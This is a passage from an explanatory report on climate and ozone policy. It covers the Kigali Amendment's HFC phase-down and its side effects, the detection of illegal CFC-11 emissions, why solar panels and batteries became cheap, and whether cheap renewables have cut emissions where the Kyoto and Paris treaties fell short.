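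Developing countries' baseline years came after the agreement, so a country that used more HFCs in those years got a larger allowance. Consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, the first year after the baseline years ended for most of them. That timing fits the incentive to use more during the baseline years, but the approaching freeze could explain the fall equally well. Worldwide production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets.

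The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat credits the schedule with preventing more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, avoiding 0.1°C of warming by then and up to 0.5°C by 2100. At the treaty's meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the Secretariat's head spoke of avoiding up to one degree, a figure that also includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment. The amendment's own effect is probably smaller than 0.5°C, because some of the reduction would have happened anyway. In 2014, two years before the amendment was agreed, the European Union had passed a law to cut its HFC supply by 79% by 2030.

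By late 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties, with over 92% of the world's population, had ratified the amendment. Malta's ratification, announced in UNEP's *ozonews volume xxvi 15 february 2026* (2026), meant that all 27 European Union countries had ratified. Iran has not, and its officials blame the delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. From 2033, members will stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified. Most governments therefore joined long before any penalty applied, although some may have joined because they expected it.

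### Who wanted it, and American policy since

Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, had the most to gain from the Kigali Amendment, and both supported it. Honeywell and DuPont had developed HFO-1234yf together after the European Union decided in 2006 to exclude HFC-134a from new car models. By 2016, the original patents on HFC-134a had expired and Chinese factories were selling it cheaply, while HFO-1234yf was under patent and cost several times as much. DuPont had been in a similar position in 1986, except that its substitute was not yet in commercial production.

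The same firms supported the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. The act limits HFC production and imports on the same timetable as Kigali. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Few climate measures in the United States pass by such a wide margin, and industry support probably helps explain it.

In 2023 the EPA added GWP limits for particular kinds of new equipment. In autumn 2025, under the Trump administration, it proposed loosening several of them. One change would let supermarkets install systems with a GWP of up to 1,400 until 2032. The proposal did not change the Act's schedule, which limits HFC supply to 60% of the baseline from 2024 to 2028 and 30% from 2029. If supermarkets buy more equipment that runs on HFCs while the supply shrinks, HFC prices should rise, which would push some buyers towards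 the alternatives.

### What HFOs leave behind

When HFO-1234yf breaks down, it turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). TFA is one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds often called "forever chemicals" because they last so long. HFO-1234yf and TFA molecules have nearly the same mass, so a kilogram of the refrigerant leaves about a kilogram of TFA, which rain washes out of the air within weeks. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but only about 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms per kilogram, spread over decades. The HFO's short life keeps it from warming the climate but also makes it a concentrated source of TFA. Some other HFOs produce much less.

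Researchers led by Lancaster University calculated that CFC replacements and some anaesthetics deposited 335,500 tonnes of TFA between 2000 and 2022, according to SciTechDaily's *The Planet Is Being Coated in a Chemical That Never Goes Away* (2026). The researchers expect annual production from these sources to peak sometime between 2025 and 2100, a range so wide that it gives little idea of when the problem will ease.

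The harm from TFA is uncertain. The European Chemicals Agency classifies it as harmful to aquatic life, and Germany's chemicals office has proposed classifying it as potentially toxic to human reproduction. Some other agencies consider present levels too low to threaten health directly. The stronger argument for caution is that TFA accumulates and nobody has a practical way to remove it, so if harm is confirmed later, little of the contamination could be undone. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that civil-society groups at the November 2026 meeting named PFAS from refrigerants among the threats to the treaty's legacy.

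Making the substitutes also does some damage. Carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for HFOs, is itself an ozone-depleting chemical. The Protocol exempts such chemicals when factories use them up as feedstocks to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues re-examined that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they estimated that about 3.6% escapes and found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

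Several times, new refrigerants have reduced the harm that regulators were measuring but caused another that they were not. CFCs came into use around 1930 as the safe option, because the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced could poison people in their kitchens. Companies later chose HFCs because they do not deplete the ozone layer, and then HFOs because they also do little to warm the climate.

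The second harm was sometimes foreseeable. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, listed HFCs among the gases to cut. But the Montreal Protocol scored chemicals only on ozone depletion, so an HFC with a GWP in the thousands scored zero, the same as a hydrocarbon with a GWP close to zero. If two products both pass a rule based on one measure, the rule gives firms no reason to choose the one that is better in other ways, and they will usually pick whichever is cheaper or more profitable.

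### Unreported CFC-11

Developing countries were due to stop producing CFCs by 2010. Scientists can check this from a distance by measuring CFC-11 in the air. The gas stays there for about 50 years, so its concentration would fall by about 2% a year if all emissions stopped. If it falls more slowly, scientists can estimate how much is still being emitted. Some CFC-11 always leaks from old foam and equipment, but that amount should shrink over time.

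In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the northern hemisphere.

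Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan, which lie downwind of eastern China, to trace 40–60% of the global increase to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their pre-2012 level. According to the 2022 assessment published by NOAA, scientists identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, leaving up to half untraced.

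The foam makers told the investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Three decades after the treaty, the safe option still cost these firms more, so their compliance depended on the risk of getting caught.

That risk depends on where the instruments are. The stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be well placed to detect emissions from eastern China, but large parts of the world, especially in the global South, have no equivalent. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members discussed adding stations there at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on the terms for host countries. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade. There is a similar discrepancy between the amount of HFC-23 measured in the air and what countries report. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22 and has a GWP of 14,800.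 Members have so far responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking the scientists for more analysis.

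## Why did solar panels and batteries become cheap, and who paid for it?

A few governments, each for its own reasons, paid high prices for early solar panels and batteries, and later buyers everywhere paid far less. No treaty obliged anyone to buy them, whereas CFC substitutes became profitable once a treaty had promised them a market.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Many other products follow the same pattern, which economists call Wright's law or the experience curve:

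cost = C0(x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C0 is the cost of a unit when that number was x0, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. For solar modules (the finished panels), the learning rate has been about 20% since the 1970s, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). This means b is about 0.32.

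If the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, ten doublings multiply output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level. A panel that cost $10 a watt would then cost $1.07 a watt.

Panels are expensive during the early doublings, but few are made. Suppose the first megawatt cost $10 a watt and a panel is worth $2 a watt to an ordinary buyer. The cost reaches $2 after a little over seven doublings, when factories have made about 148 megawatts. Until then, somebody has to pay about $130 million more than the panels are worth. Over the next three doublings, buyers pay about $720 million less than the panels are worth to them. The investment is worthwhile overall, but a private firm will hesitate to make it if rivals can copy what it learns.

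### Prices in 2010 and now

| | 2010 | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar module, per watt | about $2 | about $0.10 (late 2025) | about 95% |
| Electricity from a new large solar plant, per megawatt-hour | about $400 | $44 (2025) | 89% |
| Lithium-ion battery pack, per kilowatt-hour | $1,474 | $117 (2026) | 92% |

The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives the $44 figure, which is the average lifetime cost of electricity from new plants. Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025* (2026) reports the agency's figure of an 89% fall since 2010, which implies a cost of about $400 that year.

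The cost of solar electricity has barely moved since 2024, partly because modules are now a small share of it. A complete solar plant cost $667 a kilowatt in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. At 10 cents a watt, modules account for about $100 of that, so even free modules would cut the cost of building the plant by only about 15%.

The 2010 battery price comes from Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF, who put the 2025 average at $108. The firm's 2026 survey found that the price had risen to $117, only the second annual increase since 2010. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts the increase at 5%, from $111 in 2025. Adjustment for inflation probably explains the difference between the two 2025 figures.

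Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the price increase to strong demand for grid storage and disruptions to trade. Prices also vary a lot by region, with packs averaging $88 in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. Complete grid batteries still got cheaper in 2025. Dardour and colleagues report that a system able to run for four hours cost about $140 a kilowatt-hour to install, nearly 30% less than a year earlier.

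### Who bought solar panels when they were expensive?

Gregory Nemet, an energy-policy researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traced this history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). In his account, Americans developed the technology, Germans created a large market for it, and Chinese firms learned to make it cheaply.

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the satellite Vanguard 1 carried cells into orbit in 1958. The cells cost hundreds of dollars a watt, but designers had few other ways to keep a satellite's radio running for years. The American space programme therefore supported a small industry that had almost no customers on the ground. After the 1973 oil embargo, the US government also paid for research and bought panels in batches, tightening the specifications each time. The Reagan administration cut this support sharply in the early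 1980s.

Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, began its own research programme in 1974. Its electronics companies found a market for solar cells in pocket calculators, which need so little power that the price per watt hardly matters. In 1994 the government began paying half the cost of rooftop systems. It reduced the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005, by which time Sharp was the world's largest maker of solar cells.

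Germany spent far more. A law passed in 2000 introduced a feed-in tariff for solar power, which obliged grid companies to buy the electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price for new systems started at about 51 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Anyone with a roof could work out the return in advance and borrow against it. Panel prices later fell faster than the tariff, which made the returns very attractive, and Germans installed more than 7,000 megawatts in each year from 2010 to 2012.

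German electricity customers funded the guaranteed payments through a surcharge on their bills. In 2010 Manuel Frondel and colleagues at RWI, a German economic research institute, estimated that the payments for panels installed between 2000 and 2010 would exceed the market value of the electricity by €53 billion. By early 2012, after two record years for installations, Frondel put the difference above €100 billion. Solar panels supplied only about 3% of Germany's electricity in 2011, so the policy was terrible value as a way of buying electricity. Any defence of it has to rest on its effect on the price of panels for everyone else.

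The tariff applied to panels from any country, and much of the money went to Chinese manufacturers. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded the best known of these, Suntech, in 2001 with money from companies backed by the city of Wuxi. These manufacturers bought production equipment from Western suppliers and sold nearly all their panels abroad. Local governments gave them cheap land and tax breaks, and in 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank offered the industry tens of billions of dollars in credit, of which firms used only part. When European demand weakened, the Chinese government created a market at home with its own feed-in tariff in 2011, and by 2013 China was the largest buyer of panels.

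Manufacturers and their lenders have borne some of the cost since then. Zawya describes thin margins and prices close to the cost of production after a huge expansion of Chinese factories. Worldwide investment in clean-technology manufacturing fell from a peak of $70 billion a quarter in 2023 to $35 billion at the end of 2025. Part of the latest fall in prices may therefore be temporary.

### Who bought the batteries?

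Lithium-ion batteries needed less public money at first because early buyers were willing to pay for them. Sony began selling them for camcorders in 1991, and laptop and mobile phone makers later adopted them. A small battery adds little to the price of a phone, and customers will pay extra for a lighter, longer-lasting battery. Manufacturers therefore had nearly two decades of practice making the batteries before electric cars sold in large numbers.

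A car needs several thousand times as much battery capacity as a phone, so the price of the battery matters far more, and governments had to help. California required carmakers to sell some zero-emission vehicles, the United States offered buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500, and Norway exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes. China spent the most. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that China gave its electric-car industry about $230 billion in support between 2009 and 2023, much of it through rebates and tax exemptions for buyers.

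For several years the Chinese government in effect reserved its subsidies for cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, which helped firms such as CATL grow. The result resembled the one in solar power. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 price fall to too many factories, intense competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry.

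### Research, larger factories or practice?

An experience curve shows that costs fell as output grew, but not what changed in the panel or the factory. Kavlak and colleagues tried to find out by writing an equation for a module's cost per watt. It adds up the cost of silicon, other materials and running the plant, then divides the total by the power the module produces, allowing for units spoiled in manufacture. They filled it in for three years. In 2015 dollars, a module cost $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

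Several things improved at once, and their effects multiply, which makes it hard to divide credit for the saving among them. Suppose a panel contains $100 of silicon, and manufacturers halve both the amount of silicon and its price per kilogram. The cost falls to $25. Whichever change we count first appears to save $50 and the other only $25, even though both were halvings. The study's method avoids this by dividing the $75 saving in proportion to the logarithm of each change, so each halving gets credit for $37.50.

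| What changed | 1980 | 2012 | Share of cost decline | Main cause, as the study classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Cost of glass, frames, metal pastes and other materials | – | – | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% | Mostly the semiconductor industry |
| Silicon used, as wafer thickness including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 14% | Research |
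| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | Research |
| Annual output of a typical plant | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% | Scale |
| Output that passes inspection | 75% | 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |

The basic cost of running a plant of a given size offset about 4% of the decline. Overall, research and development accounts for 59%, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing for 7%. People often attribute experience curves to learning by doing, the small improvements that come from repeating routine work, but it seems to have mattered much less than the name "learning rate" suggests.

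The authors also estimated how much of the decline was due to policies that created a market, such as feed-in tariffs. They counted all of the scale and learning effects, since both depend on sales. They also counted half of the effect of research, because companies had funded roughly half of it, presumably to sell panels. This gives about 60% of the decline. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would still be roughly a third.

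The 60% depends on some generous assumptions, such as counting every sale as the result of policy, although people also bought panels for calculators, navigation buoys and remote telephone stations. The split between causes also depends on judgement. In 2006 Nemet used a similar method and attributed 46% of the 1980–2001 decline to larger plants. Kavlak and colleagues put the figure at 8%, mainly because they assumed that a larger plant saves on labour, equipment and electricity but not on materials.

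The shares for the whole period are also little help in judging Germany's role, because $25 of the $28 fall in cost per watt came before 2001, when the feed-in tariff had barely begun. The pattern changed after 2001, when plant size alone accounted for 36% of the decline. If we add up the study's figures for 2001–2012 in the same way, market-creating policy gets credit for about three-quarters of the decline. The fall in those years, from $4 to $1 per watt, was small in dollars, but it turned solar panels from a specialised product into one that power companies would consider.

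### Did buying more panels make them cheaper?

Wright's law has a good forecasting record. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used a version that gives a range of likely costs instead of a single figure. Earlier researchers had tested this version on 50 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at those dates. Across about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

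The models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a total fall of about 23%, while the actual fall was about 80%. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

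But a forecast can be accurate without identifying the cause. Solar output grew by 44% a year for three decades, so it doubled about every two years. When growth is that steady, "20% cheaper with every doubling" and "20% cheaper every two years" predict the same costs. The second rule is a form of Moore's law, in which costs fall with time however much anyone buys. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules forecast about equally well, and that experience does not itself lower costs but accompanies things that do, such as research and effort. Falling costs may also have caused output to grow, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

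Kavlak's study is useful because it doesn't rely on the correlation. By 2012 a typical factory could make 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, while the whole world had bought less than 400 megawatts in 2001. Nobody would have built such a factory for a market that size, no matter how much time passed, so at least the savings from scale required more buyers. It is harder to say how much research companies would have done without the subsidies.

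Most technologies show no lasting fall in cost, according to Way and colleagues. They point out that nuclear power has become more expensive as countries built it, and that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A government that subsidises a product early is therefore betting that it is one of the minority that get cheaper. The odds are better once the product has a record of falling costs, as solar panels did by 2000.

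Way and colleagues gave a 95% range of $2 to $40 a megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050 if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. Five years of data can't test a range that wide, but we can compare recent prices with the basic learning curve. World solar capacity more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, which at a learning rate of 20% implies a fall in cost of about a third. IRENA's average fell from $57 to $44, a drop of 23% before adjusting for inflation and somewhat more than a third after. So solar power has kept to the curve over the five years as a whole, although its cost has recently stopped falling and the curve implies a continued decline.

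BloombergNEF's average battery price for 2020 was $137 per kilowatt-hour, and the 2026 price is about a third lower after inflation. Cumulative output has grown at least fourfold since 2020, so the price should have fallen somewhat further.

### Why did a few countries pay?

Cheaper panels are close to a public good, because a manufacturer that learns to cut thinner wafers sells to every country, and its rivals soon learn to do the same. As in the ten-country example, each government had reason to wait for another to pay.

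Several countries didn't wait because they expected benefits that they would not have to share. The United States wanted working satellites, Japan wanted to import less oil, and China wanted exports and factory jobs. In Germany, the Social Democrats and Greens who passed the 2000 law were also planning to close the country's nuclear plants, and new solar factories brought work to the former East Germany. Some Germans supported the tariff for the sake of the climate, but the industrial benefits won over people who would not have paid for the climate alone, which effectively lowered c for the government. The costs were also easy to impose because they added only a small amount to each of millions of electricity bills and did not compete with other spending in the national budget.

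It also helped that solar panels and batteries provide things people want anyway. Once the price is low enough, a company that invests in solar panels can hope to sell electricity to people who have no interest in the climate, whereas one that invests in a CFC substitute depends on governments continuing to care about ozone.

Way and colleagues estimate that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would save the world between $5 trillion and $12 trillion, depending on how much weight one gives to future costs, and before counting any damage from climate change. If German subsidies were responsible for even 3% of the lower figure, those savings would exceed the €100 billion the subsidies cost. But Germany uses only about 2% of the world's energy, so most of the savings would go to other countries.

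The industrial benefits were smaller than Germany had hoped. Chinese competitors undercut its manufacturers, and Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt a year later. The United States and the European Union responded to Chinese imports with tariffs and minimum prices, which protected domestic manufacturers but made panels more expensive for domestic buyers. Panels became cheap partly because governments and investors overestimated how much of the industry they would keep.

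## Did cheap renewables do what climate treaties could not?

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since governments began negotiating over greenhouse gases in the early 1990s. Solar panels and wind turbines have meanwhile become cheap, and in 2025 they met almost all the growth in the world's demand for electricity. Cheap technology has not clearly succeeded where treaties failed, because emissions have barely begun to fall and treaties may have helped to make the technology cheap.

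### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrial countries, which promised to bring their combined emissions in 2008–2012 about 5% below the 1990 level. A few months before countries adopted the protocol, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by withdrawing.

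The countries that stayed met their targets, some of them by buying credits. Much of their reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which had mostly happened before the negotiations. China had no limit, and its emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. World emissions in 2012 were about 50% higher than in 1990.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but produced only a short, non-binding political accord. The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned the accord's approach into a treaty. Each country must submit a pledge and report on its progress, but it chooses what to pledge and faces no penalty for falling short. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and left again on 27 January 2026.

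Barrett's models predict this pattern, in which a treaty can have many members if it requires little of them. The Paris goal was to keep warming well below 2°C. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed since last year, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

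### Emissions avoided, growth halted, emissions cut

Claims about what renewables have achieved often confuse the coal power they avoided with a fall in total coal power. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity from coal, and demand grows by 10. If solar output grows by 4, coal output rises to 106 instead of 110. Solar has avoided 4 units of coal power, but the country burns more coal than before. Coal use falls only if solar output grows by more than 10.

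The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) estimates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, equal to 8% of energy-related emissions. Solar panels accounted for half of the avoided emissions. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that clean electricity alone avoided 10.3 billion tonnes.

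The two estimates differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without clean energy. Clean sources generated about 13,700 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the higher estimate works out to about 750 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for fossil-fuel plants. Deng and colleagues therefore seem to have assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have replaced all clean electricity, including the output of old dams and nuclear plants. The IEA's figure is the better guide to how recent equipment has affected emissions.

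Renewables have nearly halted the growth of fossil-fuel electricity. Developers added a record 814,000 megawatts of solar and wind capacity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *'Unlike anything seen before'* (Stone, 2026). Argus Media, citing the energy think tank Ember, reports that electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours that year and clean generation by 887, so fossil generation fell by 0.2%. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that Ember calls this the first such fall caused by structural change rather than a crisis.

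In 2025, solar and wind together supplied 17% of the world's electricity and fossil fuels supplied 57%, according to Ember's *World* (2026). Solar alone passed 10% in the first half of 2026 (Sánchez Molina, 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*).

The halt may not last in every country. Fossil generation fell in India in 2025, partly because an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning. In the first half of 2026, amid heatwaves and a stronger economy, India's coal generation rose by 3.5% even though its solar output rose by more than 30%, according to The Tribune's *India's solar, wind power output grew over 25% as renewable surpass coal* (2026).

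Evidence of an absolute fall in emissions is weaker still. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide emissions for 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. That would be the first fall since the pandemic, but the range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Total emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

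The war in Iran also contributes a good deal to the projected fall, because it closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive. The scientists expect emissions from oil to drop by 1.9% and emissions from coal to rise by 0.6%. They estimate that solar, wind and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising demand would have caused. Expensive oil is the most obvious candidate for what offset the remaining third. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects emissions to rebound when the oil shock ends, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

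Fossil fuels and renewables have both grown over the past decade. Wind and solar grew fivefold, while coal grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* (2026).

The best evidence that this could change comes from China, which emits 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates that the country's emissions fell by 0.3% in 2025, and the Global Carbon Project expects a fall of 0.9% in 2026. China's pledge under Paris required only a peak before 2030, so it was not just complying with a treaty. But cheap solar was not the only cause of the 2025 fall, because emissions from cement dropped by 7% that year as construction slumped. Without that drop, the national total would have risen slightly. UNEP's preliminary figures,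 which cover all greenhouse gases, show an increase for China in 2025, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

### Pakistan and Texas

If a low price alone can spread a safe option, the option should spread even in places with little climate policy. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17,000 megawatts of solar panels, equal to more than a third of its grid's total generating capacity. Households, factories and farms bought most of them with their own money. The price of grid electricity had more than doubled in about three years, partly because the government had promised to pay power plants whether or not they ran. Chinese panels had become so cheap that a buyer could recover the cost within a few years, so c in the ten-country example was below zero for these buyers.

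Policy still made a difference. The Pakistani government had exempted panels from sales tax and let owners sell surplus power to the grid at about 27 rupees a kilowatt-hour. As customers left the grid or bought less from it, the cost of idle power plants fell on those who remained, including many too poor to buy panels. In 2025 the government taxed imported panels and moved to cut the price for surplus power to 10 rupees.

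Pakistan needs less imported gas because of the panels and has arranged to postpone or divert deliveries. The panels have also led people to use more energy. A farmer pays for every hour a diesel pump runs but can run a solar pump all day at no extra cost, which worries people who monitor groundwater. Some of the panels' output meets this extra demand instead of replacing fossil fuels, so they avoid fewer emissions than their total output suggests.

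Texas has no carbon price, and its leaders are mostly hostile to climate policy. Yet it generates more wind power than any other US state and has overtaken California in large solar plants. Wind and solar met about 36% of demand on its main grid in the first nine months of 2025. Developers in Texas have plenty of land, get permits quickly, and can connect to the grid at their own commercial risk.

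Renewables in Texas also had public help. Governor George W. Bush signed a renewable energy mandate in 1999, and federal tax credits lowered costs for decades. State regulators then ordered about $7 billion of power lines to carry wind power from the west of the state to its cities, and charged electricity customers for them. These earlier energy policies are part of the reason Texas could do without much climate policy in 2025. The state still emits more carbon dioxide than any other, because its economy keeps growing and gas is also cheap there.

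### What cheap solar power does not reach

Electricity provided only 23% of the energy that people and businesses used in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). The article's IEA figures imply that power stations emitted about 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is a little over a third of carbon dioxide emissions from energy and about a quarter of all greenhouse gas emissions. Even if all electricity came from solar and wind, most emissions would remain.

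Electric cars and heat pumps can let clean electricity replace fuel used for driving and heating. Other sources of emissions are harder to replace. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide when they turn limestone into lime, whatever fuel heats them. Most steelmakers use coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore, and chemical companies use oil, gas and coal as raw materials. Emissions from China's chemical industry grew by 12% in 2025 while those from almost every other major sector fell. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and cheap solar power doesn't reduce methane from cattle.

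Within the power sector, the grid often limits renewables. Solar panels generate most at midday, so each new panel adds supply when electricity is already plentiful and worth less. Batteries help, and Sánchez Molina reports Ember's estimate that they could shift 34% of new solar generation to other hours in 2026. Countries also need power lines, and in Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), the IEA warns that too little investment in grids and storage could delay renewables and raise their cost.

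Existing coal plants are another obstacle because their owners have already paid for them. A new solar plant may produce electricity for $44 a megawatt-hour, compared with $70 for a new coal plant, but an old coal plant may need only $35 to cover fuel and running costs. Cheap solar therefore stops people from building new coal plants long before it leads them to close old ones. Some governments also want to keep their coal plants. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* (2026) describes how the oil crisis has strengthened the case in Asia for both solar power and coal as a backup.

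Owners of fossil fuels might respond to cheap renewables by selling faster. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox in 2008. Suppose an oil producer can make a profit of $40 on a barrel today or $65 in ten years. $40 invested at 5% interest grows to about $65 in that time, so the producer has no reason to hurry. If it expects electric cars to reduce the later profit to $50, it earns more by selling today. When many producers do this, the price of oil falls and people burn more of it in the near term.

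The strict version of the argument, in which producers eventually sell all their oil and a cheap substitute only makes warming come sooner, seems too pessimistic. Some oil is expensive to extract and will stay in the ground if the price falls far enough. Coal is so abundant that its owners gain little by saving it for later. Producers also need years and a lot of capital to open new fields, and they will hesitate to invest if they expect demand to shrink.

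In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014), Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf tested the idea on a 1990 American law that limited sulphur dioxide from coal plants from 1995. They found strong evidence that coal prices fell after the announcement, but only some indication that plants burned more coal. Other regulations and market conditions seem to have kept the lower prices from having their full effect on coal use. The fall in prices is still a reason to expect that drivers elsewhere will use some of the oil that electric cars save.

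The IEA's projections take account of most of these obstacles. If governments keep only their current policies, energy emissions stay near 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite selon le dernier rapport* (2026). The agency has long underestimated solar power, so this projection may be too high. But it would have to be far too high for cheap renewables to meet the Paris goal without much stronger policy.

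### Free riding or domestic conflict?

The ten-country example treats each country as a single actor that is reluctant to cut emissions because other countries would share the benefit. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger dispute this account in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). Drawing on policy data, archives and interviews, they argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free riding. They think the main conflict is within countries, between people who would gain from climate policy and people who would lose.

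Some of the record fits their account. European countries and Japan ratified Kyoto after the United States rejected it in 2001, and no other country left Paris when the United States did in 2020. But this is weaker evidence against free riding than it looks, because a free rider in the ten-country example also makes the same choice whatever the others do. Both theories therefore predict that countries will ignore one another's choices. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg made a similar objection in a 2023 comment on the article. Aklin and Mildenberger say that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, and object to treating that behaviour as proof of free riding.

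Policy reversals are more useful for distinguishing the theories. The United States joined Paris under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden, and left again under Trump. The benefit it would share with other countries from cutting emissions changed little over that decade, but the groups with influence in Washington changed a lot. Free riding may still explain why even enthusiastic governments have rarely done enough to meet the Paris goal.

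If the conflict is mainly domestic, a low price solves less than it appears to. Suppose replacing coal with solar power would save ten million customers $20 each a year and cost a coal company $50 million. The country would gain $150 million overall, so c is well below zero. But few customers will campaign over $20, while the company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying. If solar gets cheaper and each customer's saving rises to $30, the company still loses $50 million and has just as much reason to fight the change.

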